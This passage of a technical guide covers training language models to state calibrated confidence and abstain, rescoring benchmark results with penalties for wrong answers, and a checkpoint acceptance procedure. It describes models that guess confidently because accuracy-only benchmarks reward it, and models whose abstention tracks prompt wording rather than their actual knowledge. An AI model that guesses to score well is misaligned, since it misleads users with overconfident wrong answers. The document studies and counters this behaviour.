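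Supervised preparation can still reduce accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Before training a model with RLCR on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of careful analysis. This raised AUROC on familiar problems from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. An extra instruction in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from how the model wrote its final answers, not from lost knowledge.

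### Choosing a method

RLCR is a good starting point because its reward is simple and has a clear theoretical justification. Each of the other methods is worth its added complexity when a developer has the problem it addresses.

| Situation | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers many training questions correctly, and users need to see a probability | RLCR, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation | Accuracy on hard and unfamiliar questions, compared with a binary-reward run |
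| Overstated confidence does more harm than understated confidence | A safe reward that leans towards caution | Accuracy during training, and whether average confidence falls too far below it |
| RLCR lowers accuracy on hard problems | DCPO | Whether answers with the highest stated confidence are right more often than stated, and those with the lowest less often |
| The developer needs an estimate before the model reasons, or better calibration on unfamiliar tasks | CALIBER | How many different values the first estimate takes, and whether the second separates right answers from wrong ones |
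| Software reads the confidence and has access to token probabilities | CREDO | Calibration on tasks outside the training data |
| The model states the same few values before training | CalibSFT, then one of the methods above | AUROC after reinforcement learning, and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks after the supervised stage |
| The developer designs a new reward | Any reward that meets Tan and colleagues' conditions | Accuracy by difficulty, and the number of empty or "unknown" answers with zero confidence |

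## Scoring and selecting models so that guessing does not win

Developers choose among many checkpoints (saved copies of the model), often from several training runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy can undo the effect of an abstention reward. In the TruthRL experiment, for example, selecting on accuracy alone would favour the models trained with the binary reward, which gave far more wrong answers than those trained with the abstention reward.

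Accuracy can also favor guessing when we compare checkpoints from a single training run. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, a model learns to abstain on 30 questions that it would guess right 20% of the time. It gives 24 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones, so an earlier checkpoint that still guessed has the higher accuracy.

### Rescoring GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

In a September 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The table adds scores at three penalties. Each score is the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the penalty times the number of wrong answers.

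| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score, penalty 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini comes out ahead only if the penalty is below about 0.04, meaning that a wrong answer does less than one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-mini is the better choice for almost any purpose, but fewer than half of its attempts were right, so at a penalty of 1 it still scores slightly below a model that never answers.

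The choice of penalty can also change the ranking of models that all sometimes abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. o1-preview was first at a penalty of 1 but fifth at 2. Developers should therefore choose a penalty before looking at the results.

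o4-mini's small lead in accuracy came from guessing more often. When Kalai and colleagues ran both models again for their 2026 paper, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. They then told both models always to make their best guess, and the order reversed, with 20.2% for o4-mini and 21.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and gained about 6 right answers, so it had been right to abstain on most of them.

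### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine, including GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

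Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some newer evaluations penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks need to change.

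Ravikumar considers the objection that developers have already made models such as GPT-5-mini abstain more without any such reform. He replies that reasoning training still reduced abstention by an average of 24% on AbstentionBench. However, that average covers only two pairs of models. The evidence doesn't show that progress depends on public leaderboards. In any case, developers can change the rule for choosing their own checkpoints without waiting for leaderboards to change.

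### Stating the penalty in the question

A drawback of rescoring is that the model answered or abstained without being told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose what they call an open rubric, which adds the scoring rule to the question. For a penalty of 1, the added text might explain that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For a penalty of 0, the text tells the model to guess.

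They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. In this check, the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains.

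The table shows the average score per question without and with the check.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
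| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 0, the score is accuracy. When the question didn't state the rule, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. But judging from the scores, for every 100 questions the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones from Gemini 3 Pro, and about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from GPT-5.

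When the question stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, however, the question told the model never to abstain, so the researchers used a different check, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. At penalties of 1 and above, the original check helped whether or not the question stated the rule. The incentive to adopt it therefore comes mainly from penalising errors, which a developer can do when marking, without changing the questions.

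Stating the rule also raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1, because the model could take the penalty into account. It makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge too. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess, while Gemini 3 Pro's didn't change, so part of the original gap between them arose because Claude abstained more readily.

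At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. Always abstaining would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempts were right. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. We can't tell from the scores whether the models overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule. All four models now have successors that may do better.

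### Users rarely state a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but they defend stating it because the right penalty depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model can lose points because it judged the harm differently from the test's designer. They suggest that questions without a stated penalty could measure how well a model judges the harm of an error, though they note that assessing different harms is difficult.

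A developer who knows how people will use the product can grade answers to ordinary questions with a penalty for errors that suits the product. They can separately test whether the model adapts when the question states the penalty.

### Does a model follow the rule or react to the wording?

A model might also learn to abstain only when a question states the rules. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life, and write that accuracy-based tests keep models "always in exam mode". They consider it correct for a model to guess when told to and abstain otherwise. But their reply assumes that the model will abstain appropriately when no rule is stated, which an open rubric doesn't test.

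*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) strengthens this objection, at least for small models. Moon tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts included a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
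|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more as the threshold rose. These models hardly responded to the threshold, and without the extra line they abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. Adding the line had a much larger effect, even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A developer who tested only one threshold, with the line included, would see 91% abstention and might wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule.

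Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered at least 93%. The model's learned abstention therefore depended on wording unrelated to its chance of being right.

These models are small, and the four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the penalty. A good test should still keep the offer to abstain constant and change only the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this with 11 frontier models. Its prompts for grade-school math problems all allow "I don't know"; some mention no penalty, and others set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer.

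### Hedged answers and the case for reporting calibration

Marking each reply as right, wrong or an abstention leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". Kalai and colleagues describe the three categories as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged answers too. Until evaluations do, results depend heavily on how the grader classifies hedges. For one reasoning model, a grader that judged the content of each reply counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked the first sentence for an abstention phrase counted 1%. Moon recommends checking important comparisons with a second, validated way of classifying abstentions.

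Having the model state a probability avoids the problem for short answers, because the Brier score can give a doubtful answer partial credit. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that calibration should be a main criterion in every evaluation. If two models are each right 90% of the time, but only one has low confidence in its errors, that model is far more useful. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that major leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat a missing score as they would missing training settings.

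They consider this compatible with penalising errors, and a developer needs both. An extra column of scores doesn't help if people still choose models by accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error, which was above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, but its primary measure is still accuracy. Calibration scores can also mislead when models abstain at different rates. Ravikumar points out that a model will look better calibrated simply because it answers only when confident, so its calibration score should appear next to its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

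Neither proposal is ready for long answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that defining confidence and correctness for open-ended text is an unsolved problem, and Ravikumar limits his scoring scheme to questions with a definite answer. For biographies or reports, developers still have to check individual claims.

### An acceptance procedure

Before training begins, a developer can choose the tests a checkpoint must pass and set aside test questions that won't be used to train the model or choose the training settings.

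1. **Score the answers at several penalties.** Mark one set of answers at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and compare each score with zero, the score for always abstaining. Then ask the questions again with each penalty stated, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If abstention doesn't rise with the penalty, the model isn't following the rule. Higher penalties require more questions, because each error changes the score more. With GPT-5-mini's results on 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 0 and about 7 at a penalty of 3.

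2. **Measure coverage of known questions.** As when monitoring an abstention penalty, use questions that the starting model answered correctly in every sample. A large drop in coverage is a failure even if the score at a high penalty has improved. Ravikumar also recommends reporting abstention separately for different languages and groups, along with accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. If a model abstains more in Swahili than in English but is equally accurate when it does answer, it may be too cautious in Swahili.

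3. **Test calibration on unfamiliar data.** Report ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and coverage on questions from a source that played no part in training. Good results on familiar questions aren't enough. Moon had software withhold answers whose estimated chance of being right was below 75%. When Moon adjusted those estimates using the test questions' own labels, the average score was slightly better than always abstaining. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, it was worse.

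4. **Include unanswerable questions.** Some should lack necessary information and others should ask about things that don't exist. Ravikumar gives the example of asking for the current time in a particular place when the model has no tool to look it up. Mix these with similar questions that do have answers, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Repeat some with an unrelated instruction about length or style, which would reveal the weakness that Moon found. Count refusals on safety grounds separately, because they don't show whether the model recognises what it can't know.

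5. **Compare each checkpoint with the one before its training stage.** Use the same questions and prompts for both, and run all the tests. In the four model families Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points between demonstration training and preference training, with almost no change in accuracy. Over the same stage, scores on short factual questions with a stated penalty improved in all four. A developer who ran only one of these tests would miss either the harm or the improvement.

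If a checkpoint fails a test that the previous one passed, the developer knows which stage to change. Among the checkpoints that pass, the developer should keep the one that scores highest under the penalty that suits the product, and use accuracy only to break ties.
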